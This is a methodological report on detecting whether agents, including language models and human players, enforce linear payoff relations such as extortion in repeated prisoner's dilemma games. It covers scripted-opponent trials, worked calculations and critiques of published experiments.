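A test can wrongly conclude that agent X enforces a relation when all of X's co-players enforce it. For example, if X meets only agents that play tit-for-tat, its payoffs will be nearly equal to theirs however it plays. Testers can check for this by having other agents play the same co-players. If those agents' results fall on the same line as X's, the co-players are probably responsible.

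Payoffs from a single pair can't identify which agent enforces the relationship. Repeating the match many times does not help, because the payoffs then vary only by chance. For the same two coin-tossers, for example, a regression of Y's average payoff on X's has an expected slope of −0.69, while the line that X enforces has a slope of −0.43 and the line that Y enforces has a slope of −2.33 on the same axes. With a log of every round, the investigator can test each agent's strategy separately.

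Both agents may also be enforcing relations. Ueda and Tanaka proved that these relations are always compatible, in games with any number of players and actions. X therefore cannot guarantee itself a fixed lead in a symmetric game. If it could enforce a lead of 1 point per round, Y could do the same, and each would have to finish ahead of the other.

Two different lines generally cross at one point, so the two agents together fix both payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues give formulas for that point. The table applies them to the strategies used here, with X playing strong extortion in every row.

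| What Y enforces | π_X | π_Y |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of X, factor 3 | 1 | 1 |
| X's average at 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Generosity towards X, factor 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 1 | 1 |

In each row, both agents enforce a payoff relation, yet the pair's payoffs are a single point. Ueda and Tanaka also show that the agents' relations must be independent, meaning that neither merely repeats the other, if each agent has some chance of changing its move after every outcome. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition, because it always repeats its move after CC and DD. Two agents that play it enforce the same line, and their opening moves determine whether they both average 3, 2.5 or 1.

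The investigator can separate the two agents' contributions by replacing one agent at a time. In the third row, pairing X with new co-players would spread the points along X's extortion line, while pairing Y with new co-players would spread them along Y's generous line.

In the pricing experiment, high prices depended on which algorithms were paired. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). Algorithms that had trained together scored 0.67. When the researchers paired them with algorithms from other training runs and prevented further learning, the score fell to 0.13. An investigator who studied only the original pairs could therefore have attributed to each algorithm a strategy it did not have.

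## Trials with scripted co-players

An investigator who can choose X's co-players can run a trial instead of waiting for an informative log. The investigator writes programs with known strategies and has X play each of them. One reason to script one side comes from Hilbe and colleagues, who doubt that an experiment with two human players could show that withholding cooperation is a costly punishment, because the other player might be an unconditional defector, against whom defecting is the best reply. In their experiment, the programs were the enforcers. To test a suspected enforcer, the investigator reverses the roles, so the suspect plays as X and the programs as Y.

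### What scripting adds

Scripting creates the spread in payoffs that a passive log may lack and removes the flattening caused by payoff noise. In the earlier example, noise reduced a slope of 1/3 to 0.24 in 60-round matches, and adding co-players did not help. But when X plays the same program many times, the investigator can average those matches before fitting the line, and averaging more matches reduces the noise further. With 20 matches against each of three programs, the expected slope is 0.33.

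If the investigator assigns programs to tasks at random, shared shocks also stop mattering, because hard tasks are no more likely to go with one program than with another. Using every task once with each program is better still, because a shift that affects all the programs equally cancels out when the investigator compares them.

A trial can show which agent is responsible for a payoff relationship, because the investigator knows what each program enforces. A program that always cooperates puts every match on a line with a slope of −3/2, whatever X does, and one that always defects puts every match on a line with a slope of −4. If the average payoffs from X's matches against several such programs fall on one rising line, the programs did not produce that line. The investigator should fit the line to the program averages, because chance scatters individual matches along the programs' falling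 lines.

### The three-co-player test

The simplest version uses three programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one tosses a coin in every round. The table gives the long-run average payoffs (π_X, π_Y) for three strategies of X. These figures and the other calculations in this section are original.

| X's strategy | Y always cooperates | Y always defects | Y tosses a coin | The three points |
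|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | (3.73, 1.91) | (1, 1) | (2.56, 1.52) | On a rising line |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, opening with cooperation | (3, 3) | (0.5, 3) | (2.25, 2.25) | Not on a line |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | (4, 1.5) | (0.5, 3) | (2.25, 2.25) | On a falling line |

The investigator draws the line through the first two points and uses it to predict the third. For strong extortion, the line passes through 1.52 when X averages 2.56, which matches the third point. Win-stay, lose-shift fails because its third point is well below the horizontal line through the other two. The half-cooperator passes, as any unconditional strategy would, but its line slopes downward.

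For a memory-one X, one can work out exactly which strategies pass. Let *a* be the long-run rate at which X cooperates with the full cooperator, and *b* the rate at which it cooperates with the constant defector. Write P for 1 − p_CC + p_DC and Q for 1 − p_CD + p_DD. Then *a* = p_DC/P and *b* = p_DD/Q, and X cooperates with the coin-tosser at the rate *r* = (p_DC + p_DD)/(P + Q). The three points are

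- (5 − 2a, 3a)
- (1 − b, 1 + 4b)
- (3 − 1.5r, 0.5 + 3.5r).

Setting the area of the triangle between them to zero and simplifying gives

(a − b) × [P(3 − a) − Q(2 − b)] = 0.

The expression in square brackets is the contrast with its sign reversed. So X passes only if it plays a ZD strategy or cooperates equally often with the full cooperator and the constant defector. The strategy that repeats its first move forever is an exception, because P and Q are both zero. If *a* and *b* are equal, X produces the same points as an unconditional strategy, and their line always falls. A rising or horizontal line therefore means that a memory-one X plays a ZD strategy.

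A falling line is harder to interpret because the strategy (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) produces the same three points as the half-cooperator but enforces no payoff relationship. Adding tit-for-tat as a fourth co-player distinguishes the two. Against tit-for-tat, both agents average 2.48 if X plays this strategy and 2.25 if X is the half-cooperator.

A second reason to add a co-player that reacts to X is that the three programs ignore X's moves, so defecting in every round is the best reply to each of them. An agent that worked this out would end up at (5, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0.5), which lie on the line of an agent that always defects. Such an agent might still cooperate with tit-for-tat throughout.

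### Designing the trial

The investigator should fit the line using some programs and test it on others, because fitting it to every program would leave none for the test. Suppose the fit to the three simple programs gives an estimated extortion factor of 3. If X plays strong extortion, a program that alternates between cooperation and defection should produce (2.73, 1.58) and tit-for-tat should produce (1, 1), both of which are on the line.

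Programs that switch tactics halfway through a match help detect memory longer than one round. If X responds only to the last round, its average payoff should usually be about halfway between its averages against each tactic alone, whichever comes first. The order matters if X plays grim trigger, which defects forever once Y has defected. When Y cooperates and then defects, both agents average about 2. When Y defects and then cooperates, X averages about 3 and Y about 0.5.

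The programs should also produce all four outcomes. Strong extortion never cooperates with a constant defector, and a full cooperator never defects, so neither program produces a CD round. The coin-tosser produces one in about 15% of rounds. With 500 rounds against the coin-tosser, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.18, small enough to distinguish strong extortion from an unconditional strategy.

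Testing X against programs that cooperate at different rates helps show where its behaviour changes. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models play against random opponents with various defection rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. A trial with only these opponents would have missed the models' less forgiving behaviour at higher defection rates.

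The number of rounds needed depends on how precisely the investigator wants to predict the third point. If X plays strong extortion, the table gives the standard error of the vertical gap between that point and the line through the other two.

| Rounds against each program | No payoff noise | Noise with a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The gap for win-stay, lose-shift is 0.75, so without payoff noise, 60 rounds per program would detect it more than 90% of the time. A gap of 0.25 would take about 460 rounds per program to detect with 80% power. The investigator should divide these rounds among several matches, each starting with no history, to check whether X behaves the same way each time.

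Running known enforcers through the same procedure also tests whether it detects them. The Axelrod library includes several extortionate and generous programs. Its general ZD class lets the user specify a line and returns an error if the slope or baseline is outside the enforceable range. Win-stay, lose-shift can serve as a control that should fail the test.

### Language models against scripted strategies

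Researchers have run many trials of this kind with language models, mostly to measure cooperation and adaptation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used the most co-players, about 240 classical strategies, and the same payoffs as here. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing ran with 20 random seeds. The models scored about as well as the best classical strategies, or better.

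In another experiment, the scripted opponent changed strategy during the match. When it switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Ten people also played against opponents that switched. In the results table, people took 5.4 rounds to recover after a switch and the best model took 3.7, but Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. The model's reported average payoff of 4.01 is also puzzling. The model cooperated in 66.8% of rounds after a switch, so it could have averaged at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 in those rounds. Unless the cooperation rate and the average payoff cover different rounds, one of them must be wrong.

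Speed of adaptation is not evidence of enforcement. Strong extortion requires no relearning when Y switches, and its expected average discrepancy stays near zero before and after the switch. An investigator could test for this by calculating the discrepancy separately for each part of the match.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments, most of them with ten scripted strategies, and reported how often each model cooperated after each of the four outcomes. These rates are enough to calculate the contrast. When matches end at random, with a chance λ of another round, a ZD strategy has a contrast of 1/λ − 1 instead of zero.

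| Model | Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Contrast | Contrast of a ZD strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 0.99, 0.16, 0.33, 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0.99, 0.03, 0.20, 0.08 | 1.59 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 1.00, 0.19, 0.56, 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 0.98, 0.02, 0.13, 0.12 | 1.78 | 0.33 |

These contrasts are evidence against the model using a single ZD strategy with every opponent. The models almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and usually defected after anything else, much like grim trigger. The exception was GPT-4o mini in the 25% tournament, which cooperated 56% of the time after DC. But the rates combine all of a model's opponents, so a model may have treated some opponents differently from others.

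In a tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, two of GPT-4o mini's four rates are missing. It made 194 decisions and never defected first. It retaliated five times, but each time the match ended before it could move again. Matches this short are not enough to estimate all four rates for such a cooperative agent.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models against 13 scripted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. If each model responded only to the opponent's last move, these rates would imply a contrast of −0.12 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to tit-for-tat, and −0.99 for GPT-5 Nano, close to an unconditional strategy.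 However, the rates combine several games.

The prompts also revealed that matches would last ten rounds, and some models used this information. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it was not using a memory-one strategy, which cannot depend on the round number. Investigators can avoid this problem by ending matches at random or by not revealing their length.

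Other trials used the enforcers from the Kiel and Hamburg experiment as the scripted co-players. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models play 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of the four programs. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 12 points lower. Qwen3-8B's difference rose to 80 points with a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. These programs are less suited to finding out what a model enforces, because each one holds the expected payoffs close to its own line whatever the model does.

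### Agents that treat co-players differently

No finite trial can include every possible co-player. If X responds only to the last round, testing it against a few programs is enough. Otherwise, X could extort every program in the trial and cooperate unconditionally with one that wasn't included.

The investigator can still estimate an upper limit on how common such exceptions are. If 20 co-players drawn at random from a population all fit the line, and the test would reliably have caught an exception, then at 95% confidence no more than about 14% of that population are exceptions. With 240 co-players, the limit is about 1.2%. If the co-players come from a library of classical strategies, the limit would not apply to the agents that X will meet, because the library is not a random sample of those agents.

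Language models treat different co-players differently. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs. Das and Dube repeatedly interrupted the model's written reasoning to ask which strategy its opponent was using and which move the model itself would make next. Its answer about the opponent generally settled before its answer about its own move. In one game against a full cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

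The model's mistaken beliefs also changed its play. Its belief was wrong at the end of almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a program that always defects, and defected in response. Matches against the same program could therefore go very differently depending on the model's early beliefs.

The investigator must also decide what counts as the same agent. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described one persona to a model in two formats and compared its behaviour over ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. For GPT-5.2, the change of format shifted the cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against scripted opponents, which were the three simple programs and tit-for-tat. When the model played a copy of itself, cooperation fell from 98% to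 23%.

A new version of a model can cooperate at a very different rate from an older one. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A trial therefore tests one version of a model with one prompt, and the investigator should repeat it after changing either.

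## Studies of people and language models whose strategies are unknown

When students in Kiel, Hamburg and Hangzhou played against extortionate and generous programs, the experimenters knew which linear relationship between the payoffs to look for because they had programmed it. If both players are people, or language models with no scripted strategy, researchers can't know in advance whether such a relationship exists.

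### A bonus for finishing ahead

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 biology students in Kiel for 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The game paid a tenth of the payoffs used here, in euros. In 18 of the pairs, one randomly chosen player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both players knew who it was. In another 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus. The remaining 15 pairs had no bonus.

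Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% with it. When only one player could win it, ten of the 18 eligible players finished at least 10% ahead, compared with two of their partners. The experimenters chose the eligible players at random, so this is good evidence that the bonus made players more competitive. But it is not evidence of enforcement, because a player can finish ahead just by defecting more often. In this game, the gap between two players' average payoffs is always 5 times the difference between their cooperation rates.

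Becks and Milinski looked for extortion by dividing each match into blocks of ten rounds (nine in the last block) and regressing both players' payoffs on the cooperation rate of Y, the partner of the suspected extortioner X. Under extortion, they expected both payoffs to rise as Y cooperated more, X's payoff to rise faster, and the two payoffs to be equal when Y never cooperated. They found this pattern in both bonus groups and concluded that the players who finished ahead had probably used extortion.

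### Which slope is informative

The table shows how long-run average payoffs change when Y goes from never cooperating to always cooperating. Its calculations, like the others in this section based on published figures, are original to this report.

| X's strategy | Change in X's average | Change in Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | +4 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Always cooperates | +3 | −2 |
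| Strong extortion | +2.73 | +0.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | +2 | +2 |

X's payoff rises in every row, so that rise is no evidence that X responds to Y. Y's payoff is more informative because it falls whenever X plays an unconditional strategy. For Y's payoff to rise, X must cooperate sufficiently more often with a cooperator than with a defector. If X cooperates at rate *a* with a full cooperator and at rate *b* with a constant defector, the condition is 3*a* > 1 + 4*b*.

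The second sign, that X's payoff rises faster than Y's, is weak evidence of extortion. It holds whenever X's cooperation rate rises by less than Y's, as it would for almost anyone who reciprocates imperfectly. For the third sign, Becks and Milinski relied on the lack of a significant difference between the intercepts (p = 0.57 and 0.62), but showing that the intercepts are equal would take an equivalence test.

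Even a rise in Y's own payoff can mislead if Y responds to X. Suppose X tosses a coin in every round, while Y always cooperates after X cooperates and does so a third of the time after X defects. When X happens to cooperate more in a block, Y does too. In ten-round blocks, the regressions would be expected to give:

| | Average payoff | Slope on Y's cooperation rate | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
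| X | 2.83 | 2.38 | 1.25 |
| Y | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Both payoffs rise from slightly above the mutual-defection payoff, and X's rises about three times as fast. An investigator could easily mistake this for extortion with a factor of 3, even though X ignores Y. The regression shows that the two players' cooperation rates moved together, but not which player was following the other. The order of the moves would show that X was not following Y, because X cooperates half the time after each of the four outcomes.

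The direction of response also matters for the group without a bonus, where Becks and Milinski looked for generous strategies. They regressed both players' payoffs on the cooperation rate of X, the supposedly generous player, and found that both rose with it. By the same reasoning, a rise in X's own payoff suggests that the partner was responding to X. To learn what X enforced, they would have needed to measure how payoffs changed with the partner's cooperation.

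### Selecting players on the feature under test

Becks and Milinski ran these tests only on players they had selected. A possible extortioner had to earn at least 10% more than the partner, and the partner must not have earned less in the block in which he cooperated most. Eight players met these criteria when only one could win the bonus, and 11 did when either could. Nine players counted as possibly generous because they opened with cooperation, earned less than the partner and returned the partner's cooperation more than half the time.

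These criteria overlap with the features then tested for. The rule about earning 10% more puts every selected extortioner on the extortionate side of the diagonal in a payoff plot. The rule about the partner's most cooperative block removes many of the matches in which cooperation cost the partner money, so the remaining partners are more likely to have a rising slope.

Some players would qualify by chance alone. If both players tossed coins for 49 rounds, one of them would finish at least 10% ahead in about 60% of pairs. In roughly 30% of those pairs, the partner would earn at least as much in his most cooperative block as he averaged in the others. Nearly one pair in five would therefore contain a possible extortioner. The experiment found more than that, so coin-tossing does not explain the results well. But the reported p-values are not adjusted for the selection and are probably too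 small. Selecting players on the first 30 rounds and testing them on the last 19 would have avoided much of the problem.

### One payoff against the other

Becks and Milinski also regressed the partner's average payoff on the selected player's average payoff, with one point per pair. Extortionate and generous strategies should both produce an upward-sloping line.

| Group | Pairs | t statistic for the slope | p-value |
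|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, possible generous players | 9 | −2.63 | 0.034 |
| One player could win the bonus | 8 | 1.98 | 0.095 |
| Either player could win the bonus | 10 | −3.02 | 0.017 |

The slope was not significant for the group in which one player could win the bonus. The article describes a model of the logarithm of the expected payoff, in which a negative t statistic means the partner's payoff falls as the other player's rises. The software may instead have modelled the reciprocal, a common default for this type of regression, which would reverse all three signs. Either way, the slopes in the two bonus groups have opposite signs, so they cannot both support extortion.

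The article treats an intercept close to zero as a sign of extortion, which would be correct if mutual defection paid nothing. Here it paid €0.10, so an extortion line with a factor of 3 would have an intercept of about €0.07.

Even a better-fitting line would have been hard to interpret, because each point came from a different X with a single partner, and each X may have used a different strategy.

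Becks and Milinski acknowledge that they could not formally prove strict extortion when either player could win the bonus. They say that neither bonus group's behaviour was strictly extortion as Press and Dyson defined it. In some blocks with little cooperation, the extortion-like player earned less than the partner. They suggest that extortion and generosity may form a spectrum, with players tolerating a range of payoffs instead of enforcing a linear relationship between them.

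When only one player could win the bonus, the extortion-like players returned their partners' cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Becks and Milinski read this as a refusal to give in to punishment. The change also suggests that these players did not use a single memory-one strategy throughout the match.

### Players who could replace their partners

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players more power than others. In each group, a "double player" played the prisoner's dilemma with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and after every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the active single players with this person.

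A double player was classified as an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than the single players and if the least cooperative single player earned less than the most cooperative one.

| Double players who met the criterion | Could replace | Could not replace |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at least 10% less | 15 of 29 (52%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Least cooperative single player earned less | 22 of 29 (76%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
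| Both | 13 of 29 (45%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The difference in the last row is significant (p = 0.007), but it comes from the first criterion, which measures how unequally the two sides cooperated. Double players met the second criterion, which concerns the incentive to cooperate, equally often with and without the power to replace. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this power made double players less cooperative than their partners, but not that it changed how often there was an incentive to cooperate.

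The 13 extortioners averaged 2.71 on the payoff scale used here, and their single players averaged 1.61. The extortioners' gain above 1 was therefore about 2.8 times the single players', close to the factor of 3 that strong extortion enforces. Their responses, however, were closer to those of an unconditional strategy than to those of a ZD strategy. They cooperated 42.9% of the time after a single player cooperated and 20.5% of the time after a single player defected. Against an X that responded only in this way, Y would average 1.29 by always cooperating and 1.82 by always defecting. The contrast, which is zero for a ZD strategy and −1 for an unconditional one, is about −0.78.

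These rates combine data from 13 people, some of whom may have responded much more strongly than others. But they suggest that the pressure to cooperate came largely from the threat of replacement. Single players who cooperated in half the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for the rest. A record of moves and payoffs alone would not show this threat.

Hilbe and colleagues also plotted payoffs against the single players' cooperation in ten-round blocks. The single players' own payoffs rose slightly as they cooperated more, even in groups without an extortioner, so this slope did not distinguish extortioners from other double players. In the extortioners' groups, the single players cooperated 78.0% of the time after the double player cooperated and 43.9% after the double player defected. The single players responded more strongly to the other player's moves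 than the extortioners did, so part of the rise may have come from single players following the double player, as in the coin-toss example.

The extortioners' cooperation rate also fell from 43.8% in the first half of each block to 30.4% in the second half, which suggests that they did not keep to a single memory-one strategy.

### Extortion without a response

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a game in which a player can extort without responding to the other player's moves (*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*). In their simultaneous trust game, both players get the mutual-defection payoff whenever Player 1 defects. Player 1 does better by cooperating if Player 2 cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Player 2 can therefore cooperate with a fixed probability, such as 0.75, and average more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 4 if Player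 1 always cooperates.

This unconditional strategy enforces a rising line that starts at the mutual-defection point. Player 1's payoff rises as she cooperates more, even though Player 2 ignores her. A rising line is therefore not evidence that Player 2 is responding to Player 1 in this game, although it suggests this in the prisoner's dilemma.

Participants met a new partner in every round. Some of those in the role of Player 1 saw only what their current partner had done in the previous round, while others saw how often the partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds. D'Arcangelo and colleagues counted how many participants in the role of Player 2 averaged more than 4:

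| How participants played | Player 1 saw the past cooperation rate | Player 1 saw only the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a move every round | 10 of 29 | 0 of 27 |
| Submitted a program in advance | 17 of 29 | 0 of 27 |

D'Arcangelo and colleagues had predicted this difference. A Player 1 who sees only the last move cannot tell whether a defection is part of an acceptable 75% cooperation rate, but one who sees the rate can cooperate above some threshold and defect below it. All participants who submitted such programs accepted some extortion, and 17% accepted a cooperation rate as low as 25%.

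It is clearer what the supposed extortioners were doing in this experiment than in the two prisoner's dilemma experiments. Player 2 had no information about a new partner's past moves, so could not respond to them. In the version with submitted programs, the investigators also knew each Player 2's exact cooperation probability, and enforcement follows from that probability and the payoffs. In the other version, they found that participants' past cooperation rates predicted their next moves roughly as they would if each participant cooperated with a fixed probability, at least for rates above one half.

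### Asking language models for their responses

Investigators can also ask a language model directly how it would move in situations that its matches may never reach. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model the outcome of the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each outcome. They used the same payoffs as here and called the moves L and R to avoid the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma.

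| Model | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1, 0, 0.54, 1 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56 | 0.08 |

Only Llama's contrast is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.15. Its answers therefore fit a very generous ZD strategy, which would favor the co-player. In a long match, an agent with these probabilities would keep any co-player's average payoff between 2.72 and 3, while its own could fall to 0.57 against a co-player that always defects.

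Pal and colleagues tested whether each strategy was a partner, which never lets the co-player gain from exploiting it, or a rival, which never earns less than the co-player. They did not test whether payoffs fell on an exact line. In the limit of very long matches, all five strategies were partners, and GPT-4o's was also a rival. When matches averaged 100 rounds, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still partners.

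Fifty answers are not enough to establish that a strategy belongs exactly to one of these classes. A partner must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and all five models did so 50 times out of 50. But the 95% interval for each model's probability of cooperating there extends down to 0.93. If GPT-4o's true probability were 0.93 and it never cooperated after any other outcome, it would stop cooperating with a full cooperator after about 14 rounds on average.

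The answers also depended on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added that the interaction had a 1% chance of ending after each round, Llama cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and its contrast rose from 0.08 to 2. When they told the models to try to get more points than the other agent, the four besides Llama defected almost every time. When they showed Llama two past rounds instead of one and the last outcome was CD, it cooperated 50 times out of 50 if the earlier round was DC, and never if it was also CD.

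The models may not play a match the way they answer isolated questions. Pal and colleagues used settings that make answers nearly deterministic, so Llama's 13 cooperative answers out of 50 after CD don't necessarily mean that it would cooperate at random with probability 0.26 in that situation during a match. Checking this would require matches in which the co-player defects.

The matches that Pal and colleagues ran could not provide this check, because logs like theirs could not be used to distinguish the five strategies in the table. The models played ten-round games in all 15 pairings, including each model against a copy of itself, and were shown the full history. When the prompt said that the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said *exactly* ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

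### Classifying strategies from logs

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, trained a neural network to recognise strategies from a record of moves. They generated 10,000 ten-round logs from four known strategies playing against random opponents, and included occasional mistakes in some of the logs. On synthetic logs with a 5% error rate, the best classifier was right 98.4% of the time.

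They then applied the classifier and some simple matching rules to 1,800 ten-round games between agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. A second experiment used three smaller open-weight models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B) in 3,600 games of 30 rounds. The table also shows the payoff relationship each strategy would enforce.

| Label | Relation enforced | Share, first experiment | Share, open-weight models |
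|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | A falling line | 29% | 21% |
| Always defects | A falling line | 26% | 18% |
| Tit-for-tat | Equal payoffs | 21% | 42% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | None | 24% | 19% |

The classifier shows only which of the four labelled strategies a log resembles, so its results do not establish that 42% of the open-weight agents enforced equal payoffs. The 98.4% figure measures how well the classifier separates these four strategies from one another. It does not measure how often a language model uses any of them.

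In the first experiment, the classifier labelled 81% of the logs with confidence, and about a quarter of those fitted more than one strategy. Huynh and colleagues counted such a log once for every strategy it matched. A log of uninterrupted cooperation, for example, fits every label except constant defection. About 20% of the logs appeared to contain a change of strategy.

None of the four labels is extortionate, so the study could not have found extortion even if it was common. Suppose X plays a strongly extortionate strategy for ten rounds against Y, who chooses each move by tossing a coin. On average, about 1.9 of X's nine responses would differ from those of tit-for-tat and 2.6 from those of constant defection. The other two strategies would fit much worse. The classifier would probably often label X as tit-for-tat, wrongly implying that X enforces equal payoffs. Huynh and colleagues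 note that a method used by Fontana and colleagues includes extortionate strategies, but it works best for estimating how common each strategy is across many longer matches.

The design of the first experiment also limits what we can infer about enforcement from its shares. The agents knew the game would last ten rounds, and they defected more in the last two under most conditions. Huynh and colleagues also gave half the agents a cooperative personality and the other half a selfish one, so the prompt may have caused some of the unconditional play.

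When Huynh and colleagues raised the stakes from a tenth to ten times their normal size, the share of logs labelled as constant defection fell from about 39% to 18%. A fixed memory-one strategy plays the same way when every payoff is scaled equally, so the drop suggests that the models used different strategies at different stakes.

### Logs from deployed agents

No published test for enforced payoff relationships in the logs of deployed agents appears to exist, although a systematic search might find one. Related work on language models concentrates on whether agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, for example, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play one another in every combination across four social dilemmas. They compared repeated play, reputation systems, mediators and contracts, and found that contracts and mediators sustained cooperation best.

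A test of enforcement could start with results from every pairing, which show how the same model does against different co-players. With six models, however, each would contribute at most six points to a payoff plot, and all pairs that cooperate throughout would share the same point. The prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used is also a version of the donation game, so comparing a model's payoffs across co-players would not show whether it responds to them.
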